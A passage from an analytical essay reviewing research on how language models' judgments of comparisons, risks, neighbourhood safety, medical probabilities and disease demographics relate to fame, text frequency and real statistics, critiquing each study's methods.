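| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. These figures can't establish that, because they are all correlations with exposure and don't measure how closely the judgments follow page views. For people, the larger model's comparisons correlated 0.837 with exposure, and page views correlated 0.820 with it. The correlation between the model's comparisons and page views could therefore be anything from 0.37 to almost 1, so the comparisons might follow page views more closely than exposure.

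Including only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned entities also inflates the correlations for all entities together. A ranking that put the first group above the second but ordered each group at random would get a correlation of 0.75, and the best result, 0.795, is only slightly higher. The correlations within each group are modest, and they are a better measure of how finely the models distinguish levels of fame.

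It also wouldn't be a mistake for a model to judge popularity by exposure, since being talked about is part of what it means to be popular. The study measured mentions without changing them, unlike the experiments that deleted or added training documents, so it can't show that the mentions caused the judgments. It does support the claim that the models can roughly estimate how much people write about something. To find out whether models rely on these estimates when they shouldn't, researchers need questions where the right answer doesn't depend on fame.

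### A famous small city and an obscure large one

Many of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's American participants thought Bonn, once the capital of West Germany, was the country's largest city, but it was the 23rd largest. Suppose a model has to say whether Bonn or Dortmund has more people, and its training text mentions Bonn ten times as often. Bonn has about 330,000 people and Dortmund about 600,000.

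A model that picks the more famous city will wrongly choose Bonn, while one that recalls both populations and compares them will choose Dortmund, even if its figures are rough. If it overestimates Bonn's population by 25% and underestimates Dortmund's by 25%, it will compare about 410,000 with 450,000 and still choose Dortmund. Its answer will be right as long as both errors are below 29%.

A model could also mix the two. In the equation from earlier, a model's estimate depends on the real frequency with a weight of b and on text frequency with a weight of c. The same equation works for population. The model will rank Bonn above Dortmund if

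c × log(10) > b × log(600,000 / 330,000)

which is true whenever c is more than about 0.26 times b. A model that gave fame only a little over a quarter of the weight it gave population would still get this pair wrong.

A model might also wrongly answer "Bonn" because it doesn't use the two populations in the comparison, even if it gives both correctly when asked for them.

### Right figures, wrong comparisons

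This last kind of error is common in small and medium-sized models. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, including city populations, river lengths and pepper hotness. They asked about each pair of items in both orders and in six wordings, half of which asked for the smaller item, and they also asked for each figure separately.

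The models would have done substantially better if they had compared their own figures. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than guesses, although their figures often ranked the pairs correctly. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because when an answer contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth, which a model could not do. But they had told the models to be brief, so most answers probably contained only one number.

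It is harder to tell what the models used instead, because the better-known item is often the larger one. This was true for 68% of the pairs of countries, 63% of cities and 61% of rivers. A model that picks the more famous city may know its population or may be choosing it only because it is famous. Fame did no better than chance for buildings (50%) and was usually wrong for chemical elements (24%), because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known than heavy ones.

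Lehmann and colleagues separated these possibilities by sorting the comparisons according to four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the larger item also the more famous one, judged by page views?
- Does the larger item come first in the prompt?
- Is the larger item's name more closely associated with words like "longest" or "biggest"?
- Do the model's own figures put the two items in the right order?

The answers give 16 possible combinations, and the researchers took equally many comparisons from each. In the resulting set, fame favours the right answer exactly half the time, and it does so equally often whether or not the model's figures are right. They then measured the effect of fame with a risk ratio:

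RR = P(correct | the more famous item is larger) / P(correct | the more famous item is smaller)

The ratios for fame were between about 1.1 and 1.25, where 1 would mean that fame makes no difference. With a ratio of 1.2, a model that is right 60% of the time when fame points to the wrong answer is right 72% of the time when it points to the right one. The effect appeared in models of all sizes.

The order of the items had a bigger influence than fame or any other factor. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Word association had a weaker effect than fame, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. For the largest models, having the right figures gave a ratio of around 1.5.

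Differences in difficulty could explain part of the effect of fame. Where fame and size go together, pairs in which the famous item is larger probably also tend to differ more in size, which makes them easier. The design doesn't balance these size differences. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain the effects of fame and word association more easily than they could explain the effect of order.

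The balanced set is also deliberately unlike ordinary questions. A model that knew nothing about cities could sensibly choose the more famous one, since it would be right 63% of the time. But fame is a weaker guide here than recognition was for the Berliners. Their α was 0.85 for the ten highest mountains, whereas fame identified the higher mountain in only 56% of Lehmann's pairs. Those pairs came from about a thousand of the best-known mountains, and differences in fame seem to reveal little about size when all the things compared are fairly famous.

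### What size and step-by-step reasoning change

Larger models made better comparisons, but not always because they had more accurate figures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures than some much bigger models, yet did worse at comparing two items.

The larger models were more selective about when to use their figures. They tended to rely on the two figures when these were far enough apart that even rough estimates would rank the pair correctly, and to follow fame, order or word association when the figures were poor. This is a reasonable way to use fame, because a weak clue is better than a figure that is mostly guesswork. In models with about a billion parameters, the gap between the two figures made almost no difference to which they followed (0.04 standard deviations). At 32 billion parameters, the difference was 0.79 standard deviations.

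Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect on how much models relied on fame. Lehmann and colleagues had three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the rate at which the models' answers agreed with their own figures rose by nearly as much. The effects of fame, order and word association became negligible in the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion, fame and word association affected answers about as much as they did without reasoning.

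Reasoning didn't make the models fully consistent, partly because they gave different figures when reasoning than when asked directly. When asked directly, the largest model gave Mount Davis's height as 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier's as 1,686. When reasoning, it gave 1,482 and 1,547, and so correctly answered that Mount Davis is lower. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. In other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to support it.

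Leading models are now far more capable than these and routinely reason before they answer. Fame probably has little effect on their answers when someone asks which of two rivers is longer. It could matter more when a model has to answer immediately or has no figures to recall.

### Famous wrong answers

Fame could also make an answer seem more likely to be true. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions and 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked GPT-4o for 20 wrong answers to each question, including well-known, moderately known and obscure ones, then chose which ones to show based on their Wikipedia page views.

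| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Three chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Reverse | Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% |
| None of the above | One famous and two obscure, with "none of the above" correct | 14.5% |

These models' accuracy hardly changed across the versions. If fame were biasing their answers, accuracy should have been lowest in the trap and highest in the reverse version.

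Abdallah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models systematically favour popular options, but much of their evidence follows from how they built the questions. They kept only questions with at least three wrong answers more famous than the right one, which excludes many questions with famous right answers. In the trap, the right answer is always the least famous option, so a model that makes a mistake must choose a more famous one. Even random guessing would produce a strong link between choosing famous options and being wrong. The design also explains why 99.8% of certain errors went to a more famous option.

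Across all the models and question sets, 53.6% of choices went to the two most famous options. The paper's most striking figure, that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, is this share for one model on one of the four question sets.

Other evidence in the paper depends less on the construction but has its own problems. Five models first answered questions without seeing any options. When the questions they got right were repeated in the trap, they answered only 52% correctly. This would be good evidence that fame misled them if they had done much better on the same questions with ordinary wrong options, but Abdallah and colleagues don't report that comparison.

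The researchers also point out that 29% of the errors in the trap version were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. Averaged over the question sets, this is about 16% of all answers. But since accuracy was almost the same in both versions, about 17% of answers must have been right in the trap version and wrong in the reverse. Changing the options evidently changed many answers without making either version much more accurate than the other. The reverse version is also a weak control, because the researchers used the ordinary options whenever they had too few obscure ones.

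Fame could still have a hidden effect. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options may be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which would offset any attraction they have.

More capable models provide better evidence of an attraction to famous answers. On 874 questions that require several steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with ordinary wrong options and 58.7% with famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. With less famous wrong options, Claude and Gemini did about two points better than with ordinary ones. A pull toward fame would produce this pattern, but the questions still overrepresent obscure right answers, so the size of the drop isn't typical of multiple-choice tests.

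Asking the smaller models to think through each option made little difference, but the researchers seem to have read each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D right after the prompt. If so, the models never wrote any reasoning, and the result doesn't conflict with Lehmann's. A correction that made famous options less probable raised accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least famous option would have scored 100%.

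Models did very badly when "none of the above" was correct, but fame explains only a small part of this. In the paper's breakdown, they picked "none of the above" 11% of the time and the famous option 34% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure options, or about 27% each. The models somewhat preferred the famous option to an obscure one, but their main problem was that they seldom rejected all the names.

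## Do models' judgments of danger follow recorded harm or coverage?

The most direct test would be to ask current models how many people die of each cause in a year and compare their estimates with death records and news coverage. The earlier equation would then show how much the estimates depend on each. No published study appears to have done this. The heavy coverage of homicide and terrorism isn't enough to predict a model's estimates, because a model trained on that coverage may also have learned the death tolls from mortality tables.

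A few studies come close to testing this. Plečko and colleagues compared models with health and arrest statistics. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) had models rate places around the world on infant mortality, and they ranked many places correctly but put parts of South and Southeast Asia too low. Neither study measured coverage. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It adds a recent example to the prompt and checks whether the model's estimate changes, so it measures the influence of the prompt and not of the training text.

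The best evidence so far is about neighbourhoods, for which researchers have compared models' ratings with recorded crime and with how often text mentions each place.

### Safety ratings for 186 neighbourhoods

In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. The models had to reply with a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The researchers averaged the ten numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They compared these ratings with violent crimes per 1,000 residents since 2020, and with census data on income and ethnicity.

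The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its latitude and longitude, or both. A model that worked out where a place was and recalled its crime rate should do about as well with coordinates as with a name. But with coordinates alone, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating everywhere in Chicago, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.13 points. GPT-4o was the exception, at 0.67. With names, the standard deviations for all seven models ranged from 0.20 to 1.67, and GPT-4o's was 1.49.

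The ratings based on names followed recorded harm to some extent. In Chicago, their rank correlations with violent crime ranged from −0.38 to −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect ranking by crime. But for every model, the names also lowered ratings more in places with a larger share of Black residents in Chicago, or of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

Nguyen and Lin tested whether crime explained this pattern by estimating how the ratings changed with ethnicity while holding crime and income fixed. They also matched 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, one at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%. The table shows the results for Los Angeles.

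| Model | Rank correlation with violent crime | Change in rating per standard deviation of Hispanic share, crime and income fixed | Rating gap within matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
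| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

If two Los Angeles neighbourhoods had the same crime rate and household income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o mini would rate the second 1.14 points less safe. Crime alone makes about as large a difference between its ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods. The gaps within matched pairs are larger than this method would predict, probably because the pairs were not matched on income.

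The Chicago data can't show whether there is a similar penalty for Black neighbourhoods. The share of Black residents and the violent crime rate are correlated at 0.75 there, so a model that responded only to crime would give much the same ratings as one that responded only to race. With crime and income held fixed, only GPT-4o showed a clear penalty, and the researchers could find only eight matched pairs. Three of the seven models rated the areas with more Black residents slightly safer, although the researchers describe the results as pointing in a consistent direction. Looser matching makes nearly all the gaps negative (less safe where more residents are Black), but it also allows larger differences in crime, which could explain the gaps.

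### Is the penalty about fame?

A neighbourhood could seem dangerous just because people write about it a lot. Nguyen and Lin checked this using each neighbourhood's Wikipedia page views and the number of times its name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Neither control brought the penalty closer to zero in any model. For GPT-4o mini in Los Angeles, the estimate was −0.62 without the controls and −0.63 with both. (It differs from the −0.44 in the table because it concerns the effect of adding the name, not the rating itself.)

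The penalty therefore seems to come from what people say about these places rather than how often they mention them. But this doesn't rule out reporting bias. If newspapers write more stories per crime about Hispanic neighbourhoods, a model could learn to overestimate crime there even if all neighbourhoods get the same number of mentions. To test this, researchers would need to count mentions of violence in each place and compare them with recorded violence.

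Crime figures also reflect where police patrol, so Nguyen and Lin compared homicides, which are nearly always recorded, with offences such as trespassing, whose recording depends more on police activity. In Los Angeles, every model's ratings were lower where homicide was higher, with the other offences held fixed. The same wasn't true of the other offences with homicide held fixed, so policing doesn't seem to be the main influence on the ratings.

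This result also complicates the estimates above, which control for all violent crime. Fewer than 1% of the violent incidents in the Chicago data are homicides. If Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles have more homicides than their overall violent crime rates suggest, part of the apparent penalty could be a response to real danger. The researchers did map where GPT-4o mini was more cautious than the homicide rate warranted, and the pattern remained in Chicago. Adding homicide to the Los Angeles estimates would be a better test.

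The rate of violent crime per resident is also an imperfect measure of the danger of walking at night. It includes violence between partners at home, and it makes a district with many visitors look more dangerous than it is for each person on the street. I am therefore much less confident in the exact size of the penalty than in its existence, which both methods support for all seven models.

### Why hiding the name doesn't help

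Nearly all of a model's information about a neighbourhood's crime comes from the name, and so does the penalty. Without the name, most models rated every place about the same, so their ratings gave no useful warning about dangerous places. The tiny differences that remained were somewhat related to crime, but they would rarely change the whole number that a user sees. GPT-4o made more use of coordinates, and with coordinates alone it still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in each matched pair 0.34 points lower on average.

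The penalty also remained when Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o mini how each neighbourhood's crime ranked within its city. The link between the name's effect and ethnicity weakened in Chicago (from −0.50 to −0.33) but not in Los Angeles (from −0.59 to −0.68). The error is therefore more like neglecting the base rate than being unaware of it.

Nguyen and Lin also asked GPT-4o mini about neighbourhoods in the wrong city, such as "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles". The ratings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between those for the right and wrong cities. They conclude that the model responds to the name and not the place. But a model that knows Englewood is in Chicago might assume the user has made a mistake and rate the real Englewood.

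More knowledgeable models may have a larger penalty. Models that were better at telling real neighbourhood names from invented ones tended to show a stronger link between the name's effect and ethnicity (correlations of −0.71 in Chicago and −0.75 in Los Angeles). With only seven models, neither correlation is statistically clear, and the paper's limitations section describes name recognition as a poor predictor of the bias. The measure also doesn't adjust for crime, so models that know more about crime could show a stronger link for that reason alone.

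### What "rare" means

People also ask models about medical risks, and the answers often depend on words such as "rare" and "common". These words have official meanings on European medicine labels, but most people use them more loosely.

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten such terms mean. The table compares the models' answers about mild conditions with the European guidelines and with averages from earlier studies of people.

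| Term | European guidelines | People | Average of the four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8–80.0% |

A European label can correctly call a side effect rare if it affects one patient in 2,000. A patient who asked one of these models what "rare" meant might expect the side effect to affect 84 in 2,000. The models could make this mistake even if they could state the side effect's true frequency correctly, because the error is in translating "rare" into a number.

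Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, describes the results as AI amplifying people's misunderstandings. But for "rare", "uncommon" and "common", the models' average was closer to the guidelines than people's was, though both greatly exaggerated these risks.

The models probably learned the everyday meanings because most writers use them, but those meanings are a bad guide to medicine labels. Patients make the same mistake. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, in which those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its risk at 18.0%, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. So a model that gave the number would be more useful than one that explained the word. But when the researchers didn't require numbers, ChatGPT-4o left them out of 93.5% of its answers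 and Claude left them out of 30.9%.

Models also have trouble choosing words for numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on sets of 100 simulated predictions of an event's probability. The models had to describe how likely the event was, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and say how certain the prediction was. The event was a flood, cancer, a severe drug reaction or something less serious, such as enjoying a restaurant.

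The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the numbers, especially when describing certainty, and also depended on the subject. Giving the models a summary of the predictions made them less sensitive to the subject, but their choices still didn't reliably follow the numbers. As with Lovering's marbles, the prompt contained the relevant numbers, so these errors can't come from false beliefs about how often floods happen.

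"Miscalibrated" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers checked whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and they lowered its score if it left any of the seven phrases unused. They didn't check whether a phrase such as "unlikely" corresponded to a suitable percentage, so a model that consistently exaggerated every risk could score well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same seven phrases and reserves the two extreme ones for probabilities below 1% and above 99%. The most likely values in this experiment ran from 5% to 95%, so a model that followed the panel's definitions would have had little reason to use the extreme phrases and would have lost points for leaving them out.

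### Disease before and after a test

Doctors need to estimate how likely a disease is before they order a test, then revise the estimate when the result arrives. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 American clinicians had already answered in a survey, and asked it about each one 100 times. The table gives the median estimates and the ranges that the medical literature supports.

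| Case | Stage | Supported range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| | After positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | Before test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| | After positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | Before test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| | After positive result | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in urine without symptoms | Before test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
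| | After positive result | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Made-up disease with stated figures | After positive result | 2% | 2% | 95% |

In the last case, clinicians typically gave the 95% answer that ignores the base rate, while GPT-4 worked out the correct 2%. So GPT-4 could use a base rate given in the question, but it had more trouble with realistic cases, where it had to supply the figures itself.

Its errors in those cases had different causes. For the heart condition, its estimate before the test was right, but it greatly exaggerated what a positive result meant. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

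odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the test is positive in people with the disease than in people without it. GPT-4's estimates of 3% and 69% are odds of 0.031 and 2.23, which imply a ratio of about 72. The supported ranges imply a ratio of only 2 or 3, and better knowledge of how common the disease is wouldn't have fixed this overestimate.

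For pneumonia, GPT-4's estimate was already far too high before the test. Shrinkage toward 50% can't explain this, because it would not raise an estimate of 42% to 72%. The estimate may be too high because authors who describe a patient's cough and fever in detail often go on to report pneumonia. But the clinicians made a similar error, and nobody has counted how often such descriptions in the training text are followed by each diagnosis.

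The result in the urine case depended on the question's wording, which called the problem a urinary tract infection although the patient had no symptoms of one. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 answered as if the label were correct, whereas some clinicians noticed the mismatch.

A year later, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the same five cases. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's, except that it came closer to the supported range for the heart test. On 70 difficult published cases, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. A model can therefore get much better at naming diseases without getting much better at estimating their probabilities. Similarly, the models in *Benchmarking five large language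 models in medical genetics* answered nearly all the questions correctly, but their errors were concentrated in questions that required probability calculations or involved changing scientific knowledge.

Weaker models did much worse with hospital records. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients. The models had to judge whether each patient had sepsis (43% did), an irregular heartbeat (16%) or heart failure (11%). On average, both the models' answer probabilities and the percentages they stated ranked patients no better than chance.

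Gao and colleagues report that performance deteriorated for the less common conditions. The answer probabilities were always between 32% and 34%, whatever the disease or patient, which is a simpler explanation for their errors than the models knowing less about those conditions. Answering 33% every time is off by 10 percentage points for sepsis and 22 for heart failure, close to the calibration errors in the paper. The stated percentages also depended heavily on details of the prompt. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex, which can't be that informative about heart failure.

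### Do case reports make models overrate rare diseases?

Medical journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual. A model trained on them might therefore suggest rare diseases too often. No study seems to have measured this directly. Most related studies instead measure how often models recognise a rare disease in patients who have it.

Good reasoning can lead a doctor to miss a rare disease. Suppose that among ten million people, 100 have a rare disease and 100,000 have a common one. A certain set of symptoms appears in 90 of the people with the rare disease (90%) and 9,000 of those with the common one (9%). A doctor who always named the more likely disease would correctly diagnose 99% of the patients with these symptoms but miss every case of the rare disease.

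Several studies have found that models do badly on rare diseases, and these results don't show whether the models overrate or underrate them:

- *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that accuracy was highest for diseases that affect between one and nine people in 100,000, and fell almost to zero for the rarest.
- *MIMIC-RD* (2026) found that models did poorly on rare diseases in real hospital notes, although earlier work had reported higher scores.
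- In *MoBayes* (2026), a model working alone got much worse as diseases became rarer, while a system that combined a model with explicit probability calculations did not. The paper blames the frequency of diseases in medical text but doesn't measure it.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most relevant comparison in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested ten models on 360 published radiology teaching cases, including many rare diseases, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Nine of the ten models scored higher for rare diseases than for common ones on the teaching cases. On the routine cases, seven of the ten scored higher for common diseases when given only the patient's history.

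Published cases can therefore make models look unusually good at recognising rare diseases. The models may have seen those cases or similar ones in training, or teachers may choose rare cases with especially clear signs. The two sets also used different official lists of rare diseases. Language probably doesn't explain the difference, since translating the Chinese histories into English lowered every model's average score.

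None of this shows that models diagnose rare diseases in patients who don't have them. To test that, researchers would need a sample of patients in which each disease is as common as it is at a clinic. They could then compare how often a model suggests rare diseases with how often the patients have them.

### Caution can look like a mistaken probability

A model may warn about something unlikely because it would be very harmful. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens without a warning, and C the cost of warning someone. If a warning would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

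p × L > C

If a loss is 500 times as bad as giving a warning that would prevent it, a model should warn whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.2%. Someone who counted its warnings might conclude that it greatly overestimates the danger, even if its probabilities were correct.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a model with intensive care specialists at predicting which patients with bleeding around the brain would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood flow to it. The model gave fewer "low" risk ratings to patients who had this complication, but also to patients who stayed well. It wasn't better than the specialists at telling the two groups apart. Giving fewer "low" ratings may be the right policy for a serious complication that doctors can treat, but it creates more false alarms.

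What a model says about a risk may also differ from how it acts. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than people about risks to health and safety, but often showed less concern than people when the questions were about taking risks. Researchers can separate the two by measuring both how risky a model believes a situation is and what it decides, as *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does.

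Researchers can also change how bad an outcome is while keeping its probability the same. Jackson and colleagues did something similar by varying the severity of the condition and how anxious the patient sounded. Both changes made the models less willing to give a number, which looks like caution. But when the researchers required a number, the changes also significantly affected the answers for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. So the severity of the outcome or the patient's tone can influence the answer even when the model is asked for a probability.

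Caution doesn't explain the neighbourhood penalty well. A cautious model might rate every neighbourhood a point lower, but that wouldn't create a gap between two places with the same crime rate. Caution could create a gap if the model gave lower ratings to places it had less information about and those places had more Hispanic residents. But then controlling for how often each name appears in text should have reduced the penalty, and it didn't.

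## Do models' pictures of social groups match population figures?

Models' pictures of social groups often don't match population figures, but the frequency of mentions in text explains only some of the errors. The neighbourhood ratings were an early sign, because the lower ratings for Hispanic areas of Los Angeles didn't depend on how often people write about those areas. Studies of disease go further by comparing text, models and health statistics for the same groups. Studies of jobs have found that recent models write about women in most jobs too often compared with their actual share of those jobs, which seems to be the opposite of the pattern in text.

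### Which groups get which diseases

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They also wrote ten sentence patterns stating that patients with a disease are usually from a particular group, and ranked the groups by the scores a model gave the completed sentences. For 15 of the diseases, they could also rank the groups by how common the disease actually is in each, using American health surveys.

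The best test used Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile. Their rankings of social groups for each disease had almost no correlation with the real rankings. They were usually closer to rankings based on the Pile's counts, especially for gender, but the match was loose and got looser in larger models. For race, the top-ranked group often differed between the models and the Pile. The models also ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the Pile's counts put Indigenous people in that position for 86 of the 89 diseases. The paper's introduction describes the models' scores as aligned with the Pile, but these results support only a weak version of that claim.

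Models trained on other text did no better. Their rank correlations with real prevalence never exceeded 0.33. For all 15 diseases, Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men. In the surveys, Asian Americans had the lowest rate among five racial and ethnic groups for 11 of the 15 diseases, and women had a higher rate than men for only six.

A ranking that is the same for every disease can't contain information about particular diseases. It probably reflects which words are likely in this kind of sentence. Qwen1.5 models also favoured Asian patients in English and Chinese but Black patients in Spanish and French, although translating a sentence doesn't change who gets ill. The researchers could have corrected for these effects by scoring the same sentences without a disease and subtracting the result. They also acknowledge that they didn't ask the models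 for prevalence rates. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models lacked information about which groups a disease affects most.

The same problem limits what we can learn from the paper about alignment methods such as instruction tuning. On Llama 2 70B, two common methods left the order of the racial groups almost unchanged. Training on human feedback and extra training on medical text changed it more, but nothing brought it closer to real prevalence. All the methods made the model favour women over men more strongly and made it less likely to name Black patients in English. If the scores mostly reflect preferences for certain words, alignment may have changed those preferences without affecting the model's answers to questions about prevalence.

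### Counting mentions per patient

The Pile's rankings are also hard to compare with the real ones, because the Pile figures are counts of mentions and the survey figures are rates per 10,000 people. Most Americans are white, so text that mentioned every patient equally often would usually rank white people first and Indigenous people last, even for diseases that are most common among Indigenous people.

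Multiplying each group's disease rate by its share of the population gives a fairer comparison. The table does this for diabetes, using census shares from *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows the reporting rate relative to the average for the five groups.

| Group | Diabetes rate | Share of US population | Share of patients | Share of mentions in the Pile | Relative reporting rate |
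|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 57.8% | 50% | 48% | 0.95 |
| Black | 13.1% | 12.1% | 16% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 18.7% | 25% | 9% | 0.36 |
| Asian | 11.4% | 5.9% | 7% | 11% | 1.6 |
| Indigenous | 23.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.0 |

In the Pile, Indigenous people with diabetes get about three times the average number of mentions per patient, although the Pile's ranking makes it look as if writers neglect them. Hispanic patients get too few mentions. These figures are rough because the survey rates are age-adjusted, much of the Pile isn't about the United States, and the counts for "white" include white blood cells.

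Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in RedPajama, a public imitation of the text used to train the first Llama model. They counted words for race and gender within a 100-word window around mentions of 18 diseases. Hispanic people accounted for 8% of the racial and ethnic mentions but 19% of the population, while Black people accounted for 46% of the mentions but 12% of the population.

White people ranked first in the counts from the Pile, but Black people ranked first in those from RedPajama, even though some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The two studies used different texts, diseases and keyword lists, so a group's rank evidently depends a lot on how researchers count. The word "black" also often refers to a colour, and writers may mention a patient's race mainly when the patient isn't white.

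### The patients GPT-4 invents

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with each of 18 diseases, 1,000 times per disease. Of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% were Black and 81% were Black women. Women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but the real difference is smaller than these figures imply. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender GPT-4 specified, 97% were women, which also exaggerates a real difference.

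Hansen and colleagues compared these invented patients with the RedPajama counts and with real prevalence. In some cases, GPT-4 exaggerated a skew in the text. For example, RedPajama somewhat overrepresents Black people with high blood pressure and Asian people with hepatitis B, and GPT-4 overrepresented both enormously.

The text mentions Hispanic people near tuberculosis less often than their share of cases would suggest, but GPT-4 made too many of its tuberculosis patients Hispanic. Asian people also have a high rate of tuberculosis, and the text seldom mentions them with it, yet they appeared fairly often among GPT-4's patients.

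Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a strong association from a small part of the text. This is plausible, since only 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby, and a few medical pages stating who gets tuberculosis could outweigh many passing mentions. They also suggest that GPT-4 might connect an ethnic group with poverty and poverty with the disease. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training text, so RedPajama is only a proxy for it.

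The invented patients are also not reliable evidence of GPT-4's estimates of prevalence. As with the yes-or-no question about marijuana use, a model may give the most typical answer every time even if it can state the correct percentage. If 70% of people with some disease are women, the model might always describe a woman, and medical students who read a hundred such descriptions would get the impression that men don't get the disease.

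Choosing the typical patient doesn't explain every error. COVID-19 and colon cancer are about equally common in men and women, but GPT-4 mostly described male patients. Training text could have contributed, because 56% of the gendered words near diseases in RedPajama were male.

Instructions didn't solve the problem. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, the demographics of the patients it described hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black people for every disease, regardless of how common the disease is in those groups.

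### Does a hospital model contradict its notes?

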